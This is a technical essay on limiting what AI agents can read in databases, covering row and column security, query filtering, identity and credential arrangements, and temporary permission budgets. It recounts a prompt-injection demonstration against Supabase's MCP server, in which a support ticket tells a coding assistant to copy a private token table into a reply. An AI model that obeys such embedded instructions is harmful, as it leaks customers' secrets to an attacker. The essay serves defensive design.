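In the last row of the table, the measured excess rises from 53 to 56 points even though the agents can read less. Three tasks that need no database have lost access to sensitive data. The three tasks that add 9 points can read exactly what they could under the undivided permission. Their access was already excessive then, but it scored zero because it was counted as an over-wide grant.

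A fair comparison would apply the new labels to both arrangements. Under the undivided permission, the three tasks that need only low-sensitivity data would have 9 points of excess. The split would reduce the total excess from 62 to 56. Any other task that needed only the low variant, and received only that, would add 3 points to the total before the split and none after it, making the improvement larger.

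These sums assume that the classifier still makes six wrong database grants, but it might make more. If the low variant counts for 1 point, its threshold under Noyan's recommended settings would be 0.4 instead of 0.8. A task with a confidence of 0.5 would then receive the low variant, whereas today the system would refuse it `database_read`. Some of these tasks would need the data and would now succeed, while others would gain access to 180,000 cells they don't need.

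The split also creates a new kind of under-grant, where a task needs sensitive data but receives only the low-sensitivity variant. The excess score does not count these failures. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and recommends counting wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. A test of the split would need to count at least the wrongful refusals, since under-grants are already the system's main weakness.

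### How reliable sensitivity labels are

Splitting read permissions by sensitivity requires labels for which data is sensitive and labels that teach the classifier which tasks need it. Noyan's dataset labels every task as low, medium or high sensitivity, but in a sample of 60 tasks, the language model that wrote them and the human reviewer agreed on only 60% of the labels. Noyan examined the 24 disagreements and found the human right in 17, the model right in 6 and one unclear, so the model's label was wrong for about 28% of the sample.

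The medium label caused most of the trouble. When the model chose it, the reviewer chose low, medium and high almost equally often. Noyan left the labels out of all the results and concluded that such labelling needs more structured criteria. Using only two levels would remove the medium label, but each doubtful task would still need to be assigned to one of them.

Noyan's plan to use personal data as the criterion would make the decision clearer, but it would miss some of the most dangerous data. An API token does not describe a person, so a strict test for personal data could put the `token` column in the low variant, where many more tasks could read it.

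Software can label a database's columns automatically, but the results vary widely. Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025), in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, labelled 2,061 columns from 66 real tables by hand and compared several tools on them. Google's commercial tool found 63% of the sensitive columns (its recall), and 53% of the columns it flagged were sensitive (its precision). Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio did about equally well. Both tools look for patterns such as email addresses and treat every match as sensitive, even when the address belongs to an organisation rather than a person.

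Language models did better when they could consider the rest of the table. Qwen3 14B had the highest recall, finding 94% of the sensitive columns with a precision of 0.73. A combination of two other models reached a precision of 0.90 but found only 86% of the sensitive columns. Telkamp and Hulsebos report that most models had particular trouble with general identifier columns, often labelling them harmless. These models are now fairly old, so current ones may do better.

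*Making Databases Searchable with Deep Context* (2026) reports stronger results for its own system, which detected personal data with 95% recall and 91% precision. That may be good enough to draft a list for a person to check. Without that check, a company with 200 sensitive columns could expect about ten of them to end up in the low variant.

Human experts also miss columns, especially when the column's name is uninformative. In *PseuDRAGON*, Hong, An and colleagues (2026) asked eight staff at two Korean financial institutions to find which of 92 columns of financial data identify customers. There were 32 such columns, and individual experts found between 59% and 100% of them. A majority vote of the experts found 25. A language model found 29 in its first run, without wrongly flagging any others. The 32 columns share only eight names, so an expert who misread one name could miss several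 columns at once.

One of those names was `CMS_NO`, the number of a cash management service. It looks like an internal code, but it identifies customers because each number belongs to a single customer. Hong and colleagues learned this only when staff confirmed it. A tool given the column's name and a few values may be unable to discover it.

Review by knowledgeable staff can solve much of the problem, and a company doesn't have to repeat it for every table. In one test, Hong and colleagues reused confirmed labels from some tables, and rules derived from those labels, to label the rest. This supplied 83 of the 92 labels with no errors. All the tables came from one institution that used the same column names consistently, so a company with less orderly databases would have to review more columns by hand.

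Free text is harder, because a single column can contain both trivial and highly sensitive entries. One ticket message might be a question about opening hours, and the next might include a password. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) had 677 people and 13 language models rate the privacy sensitivity of 250 texts on a five-point scale. People often disagreed, and the models' ratings matched the average human rating much better than individual ratings.

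*Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agreement among the people who rated those texts was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. A small classifier trained for the paper matched a larger model's labels 74.9% of the time, and most of its errors in the middle of the scale were between neighbouring levels. In a system with only two levels, an error of one level changes who can read the text only if it crosses the dividing line.

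If a company labels a harmless column as sensitive, more tasks need the high variant, which opens the whole database. If it labels a sensitive column as harmless, the column becomes easier to reach than before the split, because the classifier needs less confidence to grant the low variant. The second error is more dangerous. A company could guard against it by treating every column as sensitive until someone has checked it, but some ordinary tasks would need the high variant until then.

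## Row and column rules inside the database

Databases have their own rules for limiting access by table, column and row, which can separate customer 4812's records from everyone else's. For the summary task, these rules can cut what the agent can read from 282,000 cells to 63, or to 28. They help much less with tasks that need every row, and row rules have no effect on an agent that connects with a privileged login.

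In a university seminar talk, *Access Control by Query Modification*, Byun (2004) traces this approach to a 1974 paper by Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong. In their scheme, the database changes each query before running it so that the query cannot return forbidden data.

### Grants, views and masking

The simplest rule is a grant on a table. An administrator can give the agent's login the right to read `customers` and `tickets` and leave out `api_tokens`. A column-level permission narrows the grant further:

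```
GRANT SELECT (customer_id, name, plan)
    ON customers TO agent_4812;
GRANT SELECT ON tickets TO agent_4812;
```

Here `agent_4812` is a login that the company creates for this one task. If the agent sends `SELECT * FROM api_tokens;`, the database returns an error. It does the same for `SELECT * FROM customers;`, because that query requests all eight columns and the agent may read only three. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* gives a similar example, in which a user called Alice may read every column of a password table except the password hashes. She gets a "permission denied" error when she requests the whole table, so she has to list the permitted columns to get the data. An agent can usually recover from this error by naming the columns it needs.

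These grants help only if the login has no broader right. PostgreSQL adds up all the rights a login holds, so an agent whose login also had `pg_read_all_data` could still read every table and column.

Administrators can also use a view, which is a stored query that other queries can read as if it were a table. The agent gets the right to read the view but not the tables behind it. A view can restrict both rows and columns, and it can make values less precise, such as by replacing a date of birth with an age band. However, somebody has to write the view in advance, which is difficult when the agent composes its own queries.

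Masking returns an altered value instead of the real one. A mask might show only the last two digits of a phone number, or replace the number with null, the database marker for a missing value. Chaudhuri, Dutta and Sudarshan, in *Fine Grained Authorization Through Predicated Grants*, proposed attaching conditions to grants, because standard SQL grants apply only to whole tables or columns. Under their design, a login could read phone numbers only for customers with an open ticket and would see null for other customers.

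A query on a masked column still runs, but the agent may mistake the masked values for real data. If somebody asks how many customers never gave a phone number, an agent that sees null in place of hidden numbers will also count the customers whose numbers are hidden.

### How the database adds a row condition

Column grants would still let the agent read all 40,000 tickets. Row-level security can limit it to one customer's tickets:

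```
ALTER TABLE tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY one_customer ON tickets
    FOR SELECT TO agent_4812
    USING (customer_id = 4812);
```

The first command turns on row-level security for the table. The second creates a policy, which is a condition that a row must meet before the login can see it. The `customers` table needs the same two commands. The customer number should come from the software that starts the task, such as the ticketing system, because an agent that could choose the number could read any customer's rows.

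Suppose the agent forgets to mention the customer and sends this query:

```
SELECT ticket_id, subject
FROM tickets
WHERE status = 'open';
```

The database first checks the grants and finds that the login may read `tickets`. It then looks for policies that apply to this login and to SELECT commands, finds `one_customer`, and adds its condition. The query now has the same effect as this one:

```
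SELECT ticket_id, subject
FROM tickets
WHERE customer_id = 4812
  AND status = 'open';
```

Customer 4812 has 12 of the 40,000 tickets, and five of those are open. The database returns the five without any sign that it changed the query. If a hidden instruction had made the agent request every message in the table, it would have received only those in this customer's 12 tickets.

One policy can cover all of a company's 10,000 customers by comparing a column with a property of the database session. In one of PostgreSQL's examples, the condition `manager = current_user` limits all managers to their own accounts, so the choice of login matters as much as the policy.

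The added condition can also refer to other tables. In slides from the University of Washington, a doctor requests the names and ages of all flu patients, and the database adds conditions that link patients to their doctors, so the doctor sees only their own patients. Oracle's Virtual Private Database is more flexible. As Byun describes it, the administrator writes a function that returns the condition to add, such as `owner = USER` for ordinary users and an empty condition for the administrator.

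Turning on row-level security for the agent affects everyone else who uses the table. An ordinary login then sees no rows unless a policy allows it to, so the company also needs policies for its support staff. When several policies apply to the same login, PostgreSQL combines them with OR by default, so a row is visible if any of them allows it. If an administrator marks a policy as restrictive, a row must meet it to be visible.

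### How far each rule narrows the summary task

The summary for customer 4812 needs 28 cells. The table shows how many the agent can read as the company tightens the rules.

| What the agent can read | `customers` | `tickets` | `api_tokens` | Total cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole database | 80,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 282,000 |
| The two tables it needs | 80,000 | 200,000 | 0 | 280,000 |
| Only the needed customer columns | 30,000 | 200,000 | 0 | 230,000 |
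| Customer 4812's rows, all columns | 8 | 60 | 0 | 68 |
| Customer 4812's rows, needed columns | 3 | 60 | 0 | 63 |
| The same, but open tickets only | 3 | 25 | 0 | 28 |

The table grant removes fewer than 1% of the cells, but those cells include all 500 tokens. It is also the easiest rule to write, and the company can use it for any task that doesn't involve tokens.

Applying the row rule to the two tables reduces the total from 280,000 cells to 68. The column grant then removes five more, which contain the customer's email address, phone number, postal address, date of birth and card digits. An agent that carelessly fetches the whole customer record therefore cannot repeat those details in its summary.

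The last step hides the customer's seven closed tickets and leaves exactly the cells the task needs. It is also the step most likely to withhold too much. If an open ticket refers to a closed one, the agent will search for the closed ticket, find nothing, and perhaps report that it doesn't exist. Leaving the 35 extra cells readable seems reasonable if it avoids that mistake.

An attacker's message can still reach the agent at every level. But if the attacker is customer 4812, an agent limited to 63 cells can disclose little that the attacker doesn't already know. None of this narrowing would change the score in Noyan's experiment, because over-wide grants don't count toward it.

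### A task that needs every row

Suppose a manager asks how many tickets each region produced. The database has no region column, so the agent has to work out the region from the postal address. It needs the customer number and address of all 10,000 customers, which is 20,000 cells, and the customer number on all 40,000 tickets, for a total of 60,000 cells.

A row rule cannot help here because hiding any row would make a regional total wrong. Under the `one_customer` policy, for example, the agent would report only one region, with 12 tickets.

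Column grants help more than they did with the summary. They reduce what the agent can read from 282,000 cells to 60,000, or by 79%, and hide every message, token and date of birth. They still expose 10,000 postal addresses to an agent that needs only regions. A view could remove those too, if the company has a function, here called `region_of`, that finds the region from an address:

```
CREATE VIEW tickets_by_region AS
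SELECT region_of(c.postal_address) AS region,
       count(*) AS tickets
FROM tickets t
JOIN customers c ON c.customer_id = t.customer_id
GROUP BY region_of(c.postal_address);
```

With 12 regions, an agent that can read only this view sees 24 cells. But if the manager then asks for the same totals by plan, the agent needs another view or access to the tables.

The company should also use separate logins for the two tasks. Otherwise, an administrator might make the report work by giving `agent_4812` a second policy that allows every row. Because PostgreSQL combines policies with OR, the agent would then also see every customer's tickets when writing the summary.

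Row rules therefore suit tasks that look up one customer or case, while column grants and views suit reports that cover everyone. Noyan's labels record only whether a task needs `database_read`, so they do not show how much of TechCorp's work is lookups and how much is reports.

### Filtering a query or refusing it

Silent filtering can also make an agent give a wrong answer. A support worker might ask whether customer 4812 opens more tickets than most customers. The agent, still under the row policies, works out the average number of tickets per customer:

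```
SELECT (SELECT count(*) FROM tickets)
     / (SELECT count(*) FROM customers);
```

Across the whole database, the average is 4 tickets per customer (40,000 ÷ 10,000). Under the policies, the agent can see only customer 4812 and their 12 tickets, so it calculates an average of 12. It would report that this customer is average, when they open three times as many tickets as the average customer. The figure looks plausible, and the database gives no error or warning.

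In *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control* (2004), Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues called this approach the Truman model, after *The Truman Show*, a film whose hero does not know that his world is staged. In *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*, Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues give the example of a student, Alice, who is allowed to see only her own grades. When she asks for the highest grade in her database course, she receives her own and may conclude that she is top of the class.

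Rizvi and colleagues proposed the Non-Truman model, which refuses such queries instead. The database either runs a query unchanged or rejects it. The administrator defines views of the data that a user may see, and a query is valid if it has an equivalent that uses only those views.

Byun explains two versions of this test. Under the stricter one, the two queries must give the same result whatever the database contains. If a student may see their own grades, a query for the average of those grades always passes. The looser version requires the same result only for database contents that match what the user's views currently show. Suppose students may see a course's average grade only if more than ten people are enrolled. A query for the average in course 101 then passes the looser version only if more than ten people are currently enrolled in it.

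In the support database, a query that counts customer 4812's tickets would pass the test, and a query for the average across customers would fail. The failure is useful because the agent can then tell the worker that it lacks the access to answer, or request more access.

Refusing a query can also create extra work. When the agent left the customer out of its search for open tickets, filtering returned exactly the five tickets it needed. Under the Non-Truman model, the database would have rejected that query, and the agent would have had to correct it and retry.

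Checking validity is also hard. Rizvi and colleagues proposed doing it with a set of inference rules added to the database's query planner. Kanza and colleagues note that the general problem may be undecidable even for ordinary relational databases, meaning that no program could settle every case. If so, a checker that must never approve an invalid query would have to reject some valid ones.

A compromise between the two models can produce odd results. In Byun's example, an employee may see only the toy department's salaries. The database averages salaries across the whole company if the query has no conditions, but only across the toy department if it has any. Adding a condition that every employee's name satisfies therefore changes the result from the company average to the toy department's average.

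In PostgreSQL, an agent that queries a forbidden column gets an error, but if it queries a table with forbidden rows, the database leaves them out of the result without warning. The manual describes this danger for backups, where filtering could leave rows out of the copy without anyone noticing. An administrator can set `row_security` to `off`, which makes the database return an error instead of filtering the result. This setting does not test whether the permitted rows would be enough to answer the query, so it is much cruder than what Rizvi and colleagues proposed.

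An easier precaution is to tell the agent which rows it can see, ideally in a note attached to every result. If the agent can see only customer 4812's records, the note could keep it from reporting 12 as the company average, although the agent might still ignore the note.

### What thousands of row rules cost

Simple policies should slow a query only slightly. PostgreSQL's documentation describes policies that check only the current row as the best-performing kind, and `one_customer` is one of these. The slowdown becomes serious when many people set their own rules for their own data.

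*Scalable Enforcement of Fine Grained Access Control Policies* (Shakya, Pappachan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem using WiFi logs from a university campus. The logs show where people were, and each person could decide who may see their records, at what times and for what purpose. Shakya and colleagues estimate that a professor's query about attendance in one class of 200 students would involve between 560 and 1,200 policies. A query about all the professor's classes over a year could involve 7,200.

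The obvious method is to add every policy to the query. With 1,000 policies, this can add as many as 3,000 conditions, and the database then tends to read the whole table instead of using its indexes, which are structures for finding matching rows quickly.

Sieve, the program that Shakya and colleagues built, sits between the user and the database and rewrites each query more efficiently. It first discards policies written for other users or other purposes. Then it groups the remaining policies under conditions they share, called guards. For example, many students might let the professor see their records when they are connected to the classroom's access point, number 1200. Sieve would produce a condition like this:

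```
WHERE wifiAP = 1200
  AND ((owner = 'John'
        AND time BETWEEN '09:00' AND '10:00')
       OR owner = 'Mary'
       OR ...)
```

The database uses an index to find the rows for access point 1200 and checks the students' individual policies only on those. The cost of a guard is approximately

rows that pass the guard × (cost of reading a row + cost of checking it against the group's policies)

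A good guard lets few rows through and covers many policies. Finding the set of guards that requires the least work is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Sieve therefore picks guards one at a time, each time taking the one that saves the most checking relative to the data it has to read.

Shakya and colleagues tested Sieve on 3.9 million connection records from about 36,000 devices. They ran three types of query at three sizes on the database system MySQL and stopped any query that ran longer than 30 seconds.

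| Method | Fastest average | Slowest average |
|---|---|---|
| Add every policy to the query | 0.86 s | Over 30 s |
| Call a policy-checking function for each row | 7.8 s | Over 30 s |
| Search an index once per policy | 0.88 s | 3.5 s |
| Sieve | 0.41 s | 0.52 s |

Sieve was 1.8 to 6.7 times faster than the best alternative for each query, a fairer comparison than the much larger gap between Sieve and the worst methods. On PostgreSQL, with simulated shopping mall data, its speedup over the standard method grew from 1.6 times with 100 policies to 5.6 times with 1,200.

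Sieve also takes about 150 milliseconds to build the guards for a user with 160 policies. Storing the guards for reuse reduced the total running time by 6% to 22%. However, when policies kept changing and the store had room for only a fifth of the users, Sieve ran slower than with no store because it spent too much time replacing and rebuilding guards.

The campus data came without policies, so Shakya and colleagues generated them from surveys and assumptions about different kinds of user. They used fixed query templates and did not test AI agents. An agent's queries would vary more than these templates, but that may not be a problem, because Sieve can reuse guards across different queries by one user for one purpose.

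Sieve's use of purpose also resembles task scoping, because an agent could see one set of rows when checking attendance and another when studying how students use a building. But the agent must not be able to state its own purpose, or it could claim whichever purpose gives it access to the most rows.

### Where the rules fail

Some logins bypass row rules entirely. In PostgreSQL, these include superusers, who are administrators with every right, and any login with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute. A table's owner also bypasses its policies unless the owner applies them to itself with `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`. This exception is easy to overlook because an application that creates its own tables also owns them. An agent that connects with the application's login can then read all 282,000 cells despite the policies. In a demonstration on Supabase, a hosted PostgreSQL service, an agent leaked secret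 tokens while using a login that bypassed row rules.

Views can create the same gap. According to Tessl's *row level security*, a third-party guide to PostgreSQL, a view uses the row rules that apply to its owner unless an administrator sets the `security_invoker` option, available since version 15. This suits `tickets_by_region`, which has to count everyone's tickets. But if the owner of `tickets` also creates a view that lists individual messages, an agent with access to the view can read them all.

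Other failures come from missing rules. PostgreSQL tables have no row policies by default, so a login with the right to read a new table can read every row. An administrator who turns on row-level security but forgets to write a policy will soon hear complaints, because ordinary logins see no rows, but forgetting to turn it on causes no such complaints.

When someone turns off row-level security, PostgreSQL keeps the policies but ignores them, so an auditor who checks only the list of policies will find nothing wrong.

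Hidden rows can also leak through the way a database runs a query. Databases usually check conditions in whichever order is fastest, and some conditions have side effects. Consider this query:

```
SELECT ticket_id
FROM tickets
WHERE CAST(message AS integer) = 0;
```

A condition in a user's query might try to convert each message to a whole number. When the conversion fails, PostgreSQL includes the text it could not convert in the error. If the database attempted the conversion before applying the row policy, the error could reveal another customer's message. PostgreSQL prevents this by checking the policy before any condition in the user's query, except for functions marked as leakproof, which are supposed to reveal nothing about their inputs. If an administrator marks an unsafe function as leakproof, the protection can fail.

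PostgreSQL's documentation describes two further leaks, but they mainly concern users who can change data. The checks that keep tables consistent bypass row policies. If an agent can add tickets, and each ticket must belong to an existing customer, the agent can find out whether customer 5001 exists by trying to add a ticket for that customer, even if it cannot see the customer's row.

The other leak can occur when a policy looks up a user's rights in a second table. If an administrator lowers those rights and changes a protected row at the same time, the user may see the new contents under the old rights. For this to happen in PostgreSQL's example, the user has to lock the row for updating, which an agent with only the SELECT right cannot do.

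Column grants have a different weakness. They can expose sensitive data when a column contains more than its name suggests. In PostgreSQL's password example, every user can read a column called `extra_info`. If somebody stores a password hint there, every user can read the hint even though the password hashes are hidden. The `message` column in the support database has the same problem. A row rule limits the damage better here because it reduces the messages the agent can read from 40,000 to 12, but it cannot hide a password or another person's details if they appear in those 12.

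Even good rules can stop fitting the data as the database changes. The agent's grant on `tickets` covers the whole table, so if a developer adds a column for internal notes, the agent can read it immediately. The grant on `customers` names three columns and would not include a new one. Naming columns is safer, but somebody has to update the grant whenever a task needs a new column.

A PostgreSQL row policy belongs to one table, so copying the table's rows into an analytics warehouse does not copy the policy. Tessl notes that PostgreSQL 18 added an option to leave row policies out of an exported database. A developer who uses this option to make a test copy and then connects an agent to that copy has to recreate the policies.

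A company can catch many of these failures by testing with the agent's own login after every change to the database. An administrator who tests as the table's owner will see every row whether the policies work or not. Under the rules for the summary task, `agent_4812` should see one row in `customers` and 12 in `tickets`, and get an error from `api_tokens`.

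## Whose rights the agent's queries run under

Row rules hide different rows depending on which login sends the query, so a company that relies on them must also decide whose rights its agents' queries run under.

A company can give agents database access in four ways. With a shared service credential, all agents use one application's login. With delegated identity, an agent's queries run with the rights of the person it serves. With a separate agent identity, agents have their own rights, set lower than the staff's. With a task session, the agent gets short-lived access that covers one task and one customer.

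The table compares the arrangements using the summary for customer 4812, which needs 28 cells. In this example, support workers may read all of `customers` and `tickets` but not `api_tokens`. The company limits agents with their own identity to the `tickets` table and the customer number, name and plan columns of `customers`. A hijacked agent is one that follows an attacker's instructions.

| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Cells a hijacked agent can read | What breaks |
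|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service credential | Whoever set up the application | 282,000 | Nothing, so nobody has a reason to narrow it |
| Delegated identity | Whoever sets the worker's rights | 280,000 | Scheduled tasks that no person started |
| Separate agent identity | The administrator responsible for agents | 230,000 | Tasks that need an address or phone number |
| Task session | The software that starts the task | 63 | Comparisons between customers |

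Only the task session comes close to what the summary needs. Delegated identity removes only the API tokens.

### A shared credential that bypassed the row rules

In 2025, the security firm General Analysis showed how an agent with a powerful credential could leak a database that had row-level security. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a developer asking Cursor, an AI coding assistant, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reaches the database through Supabase's MCP server, a program that provides outside tools to language models through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The server used a login named `service_role`, which bypasses all row-level security.

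One ticket contained instructions for the assistant to read a private table of integration tokens and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. If the assistant followed them, the attacker could read the tokens by opening their own ticket.

This was a demonstration, and no attacker is known to have used the method on a Supabase customer. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), no customer had reported a leak through MCP. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because a query that steals a table can look like an ordinary one in the logs.

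The scenario combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which together are called the lethal trifecta. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that users can easily create it by connecting tools that each meet one or two of the conditions. Supabase's server met all three by itself, since it could read the tokens, read the ticket and write a reply that the attacker could see.

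Removing any one condition blocks this kind of theft. Willison notes that running the server in read-only mode closes the route the demonstration used to get data out, because the agent can no longer write to the ticket. He still considers a read-only connection very risky. The agent may have other tools, and he points out that even loading an image or showing the user a link can carry data to an attacker.

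Running the queries under a different identity mainly changes which private data the agent can read. The agent is still exposed to untrusted text, because a support agent has to read tickets. Even a session limited to customer 4812 carries some risk. If the customer has pasted in a message from someone else, that person could be the attacker and would gain the customer's 63 cells.

Supabase disputed that its server bypasses row-level security. It said that the database still enforces the rules in full, but that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. Both accounts fit the facts, because the database enforced its rules correctly and those rules exempted the login the agent was using.

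Supabase had also tried to make the model resist such instructions. It wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands in the data and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. Supabase says these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and its main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning a business's live records. That is reasonable for a coding assistant, which can use invented records, but a support agent has to work with real tickets.

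Developers connect software to their Supabase accounts with personal access tokens. Until August 2026, each token could do anything its owner could do in every project. Supabase then began to offer tokens limited to chosen projects and permissions, although these did not yet work with the MCP server (Supabase, 2026).

Supabase's access tokens can now be limited to particular projects and permissions, according to its *Personal Access Tokens* page, so a developer can keep an agent out of other projects and away from billing. Within a project, however, the tool that runs SQL queries requires a single permission, "Database (Read only)", and the page lists no permission for a particular table or row. Database access is therefore still as coarse as with Noyan's `database_read`.

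### Running queries as the user

Under delegated identity, an agent should be able to fetch only the records that the person it serves could open. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that security specialists at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, recommend this rule. They want a company's existing access system to enforce it when the agent retrieves data, because an attacker can get a model to ignore an instruction in its prompt.

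In 2026, AWS published a detailed design for doing this. The example in AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* is a company whose Sales and Finance employees share one agent but may see only their own department's records. A request to the customer database goes through four steps:

1. The employee signs in, and the sign-in service issues a signed token that states their department.
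2. The platform that hosts the agent checks the token. It rejects the request before the agent runs if the token is invalid or the department is neither Sales nor Finance.
3. The agent passes a signed token to a separate AWS service, which verifies it and returns database credentials. These last 15 minutes and carry the department as a tag.
4. The agent sends its query with these credentials. AWS's access rules compare the tag with the key that groups records by department, and refuse a request for any other department's records.

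The agent's own login cannot read the table and can only exchange a user's token for temporary credentials. The agent also cannot change the department, because any change would invalidate the signature. If an administrator forgets to allow tags, which is a likely mistake, the credentials have no tag and the database refuses access.

AWS contrasts this with giving the agent broad credentials and relying on its code to add the right filter to each query, where one bug or successful injection can expose the whole dataset. Part of AWS's own example still relies on the agent's code to add the department filter, because the service that searches the company's documents cannot enforce it through access rules. For companies that need stricter isolation, AWS suggests a separate document collection for each department.

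For records held in Salesforce, an outside service for managing customer relationships, the design exchanges the user's identity for a Salesforce token. Salesforce then applies its own sharing rules for that user, so the agent doesn't need to filter the records.

AWS claims that prompt manipulation cannot get past boundaries enforced this way. That is plausible for the boundary between Sales and Finance. But a hijacked agent helping a Sales employee can still read every Sales record in the table, whichever customer the employee asked about. The tag could also represent a region or a project, but the sign-in service issues it before the employee has chosen a task.

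The support database has the same problem. A support worker may get a ticket from any customer, so the company lets them read the records of all 10,000. Under delegated identity, the agent gets the same right and can read 280,000 cells for a task that needs 28. Such broad rights are more dangerous for an agent to have, because it can request all 40,000 tickets in one query, while a person opens one ticket at a time and would probably ignore an instruction to copy out everyone's address.

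Delegation helps even less when the user has powerful rights. Supabase now warns developers not to give its MCP server to customers, because the server operates with the developer's permissions. In the General Analysis scenario, running queries as the developer would not have protected the tokens if the developer could read them.

Delegated identity is more useful when users have different rights. Suppose a trainee may see only customers on the basic plan. With a shared credential, the trainee could ask the agent about any other customer and get an answer. If the agent's queries run with the trainee's rights, the agent can't see those customers either.

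The arrangement also needs a user. A report that starts automatically every night has no user whose rights it can use, and running it under a manager's name would make the audit log misleading. A separate agent identity suits this kind of work better.

### A lower ceiling for agents

The data warehouse company Snowflake argues that a role that suits a person does not necessarily suit everything an agent does on that person's behalf. Under its restricted session scopes, the agent still works as the user but can do only what both the user's rights and the scope allow. An administrator can set the scope for every agent in a customer's account or for one user's agents, and users can restrict some of their own sessions further.

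Snowflake's published example has three main parts:

- agents may read data anywhere in the account
- agents may write only to one database, named `AGENT_SANDBOX`
- agents may not use three administrative roles or the `DATA_GOVERNOR` role, which reveals personal data that other roles see only in masked form

These limits would prevent an agent from deleting a production table or giving itself new rights, but they restrict reading much less. Snowflake says that agents in the example can query any table. Blocking `DATA_GOVERNOR` protects only columns that somebody has already masked, so an agent could still read an unmasked column of API tokens if its user may read it.

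Administrators can choose tighter limits. Some companies that tried the feature before its release restricted agents to named databases or schemas. If the support company kept `api_tokens` in a separate schema, it could block agents from that table and still let them read the other two. Other early users started with a built-in read-only scope and narrowed it after observing what their agents needed. This makes broken tasks less likely, but the scope doesn't restrict what agents can read until it is narrowed.

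The limit applies only to sessions that Snowflake identifies as belonging to agents, which include its own agents, MCP connections and outside agents that declare themselves. An undeclared outside agent that logs in as an ordinary user would presumably receive that user's full rights. Companies can also write data rules that apply only in recognised agent sessions, for instance to hide a sensitive column from agents but not from staff.

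A ceiling shared by many tasks has to allow whatever any of them may need, a weakness it shares with the role ceilings in Noyan's experiment. The agent identity in the table cannot read postal addresses, so it cannot count tickets by region. If an administrator adds addresses for that report, the agent can also read all 10,000 of them when it summarises one customer's tickets. The company could create a second agent identity for reports, but adding identities for more kinds of task brings it closer to setting access for each task separately.

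### A session for one customer

In a task session, the ticketing software limits the agent to one customer before the agent reads anything. Creating a new login and policy for each task, as with `agent_4812`, would work but leave administrators with thousands of logins to manage.

Parameterised secure views offer a simpler way. They are stored queries with a blank that an application fills in each time. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* recommends them for queries from untrusted sources, including SQL that a language model writes. They are a feature of AlloyDB, Google's database service based on PostgreSQL. For the support database, an administrator could create this view:

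```
CREATE VIEW customer_tickets WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT ticket_id, customer_id, status, subject, message
FROM tickets
WHERE customer_id = $@customer;
```

The blank is `$@customer`. The `security_barrier` option prevents conditions in the agent's query from exposing rows before the view has filtered them. A similar view of `customers` would return the customer number, name and plan. The application then runs the agent's query like this:

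```
SELECT * FROM
parameterized_views.execute_parameterized_query(
    query => 'SELECT subject FROM customer_tickets',
    param_names => ARRAY ['customer'],
    param_values => ARRAY ['4812']
);
```

The agent writes only the text of the inner query, and the ticketing software supplies the customer number. One database login can serve all 10,000 customers, because it may read the two views but not the tables behind them. With these views, the agent can read 63 cells.

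This works only if the agent cannot change the customer number. In ordinary PostgreSQL, a row policy can read it from a session setting, but an agent that can send any SQL could change that setting. Google Cloud's *Manage application data security using AlloyDB parameterized secure views* lists restrictions that prevent this. The inner query cannot call the function again with another value, use the `SET` command, or use certain extensions that open a new session in the background. AlloyDB also disallows `EXPLAIN`, which describes how the database would run a query, because the description could reveal something about hidden rows.

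A developer could still undo all this by letting the agent call the outer function directly, because the agent could then fill in any customer number.

A task session should also expire. The AWS credentials last 15 minutes, and Supabase's *Feature Preview* describes temporary database access that an administrator can limit to minutes or extend to 90 days. Expiry makes a stolen credential useless after the task, but an agent with access to the whole database could copy much of it in 15 minutes, so the session also needs a narrow scope.

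Some tasks start without a customer number. If a worker types "What plan is Ana Ruiz on?" into a chat window, something has to find her number before a session can open. The company could provide a lookup tool that takes a name and returns only matching customer numbers, and the worker would pick the right one. A task that compares customers needs a different scope, such as a view that returns only totals.

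A company can also combine these arrangements, so that an agent reads only the data that the worker's rights, the agent ceiling and the task session all allow. If the ticketing software then selects the wrong customer, a trainee still cannot see records that their own rights don't cover.

### When a task needs more data

Suppose an open ticket from customer 4812 mentions that customer 5001 reported the same fault last week. The agent then has a legitimate reason to read a ticket outside its session. It could stop, ask the worker for permission, or get the extra access automatically within limits the company set beforehand.

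Asking the worker to approve the agent's requests may not provide much protection. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This suggests that refusals are rare, but it does not prove that people approve carelessly, because many of the requests were probably legitimate.

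Parkinson and colleagues propose a system in which an agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time. The owner limits what the agent may borrow. A program outside the model issues the extra permissions and deducts from a budget for as long as the agent holds them. The agent sees how much each permission would use before choosing what to do, and can return one early to save budget.

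The cost per minute is

s × Σ (h × w)

where the sum runs over the borrowed permissions. The value w reflects what a permission allows the agent to do: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or rights. The value h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the forbidden combination that is already present. The main combination closely resembles Willison's three conditions, but its third condition also covers any channel that changes something. With one condition present, φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5, and with two, s rises to 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget. A condition still counts after the agent returns the permission, because the data may still be in the model's context.

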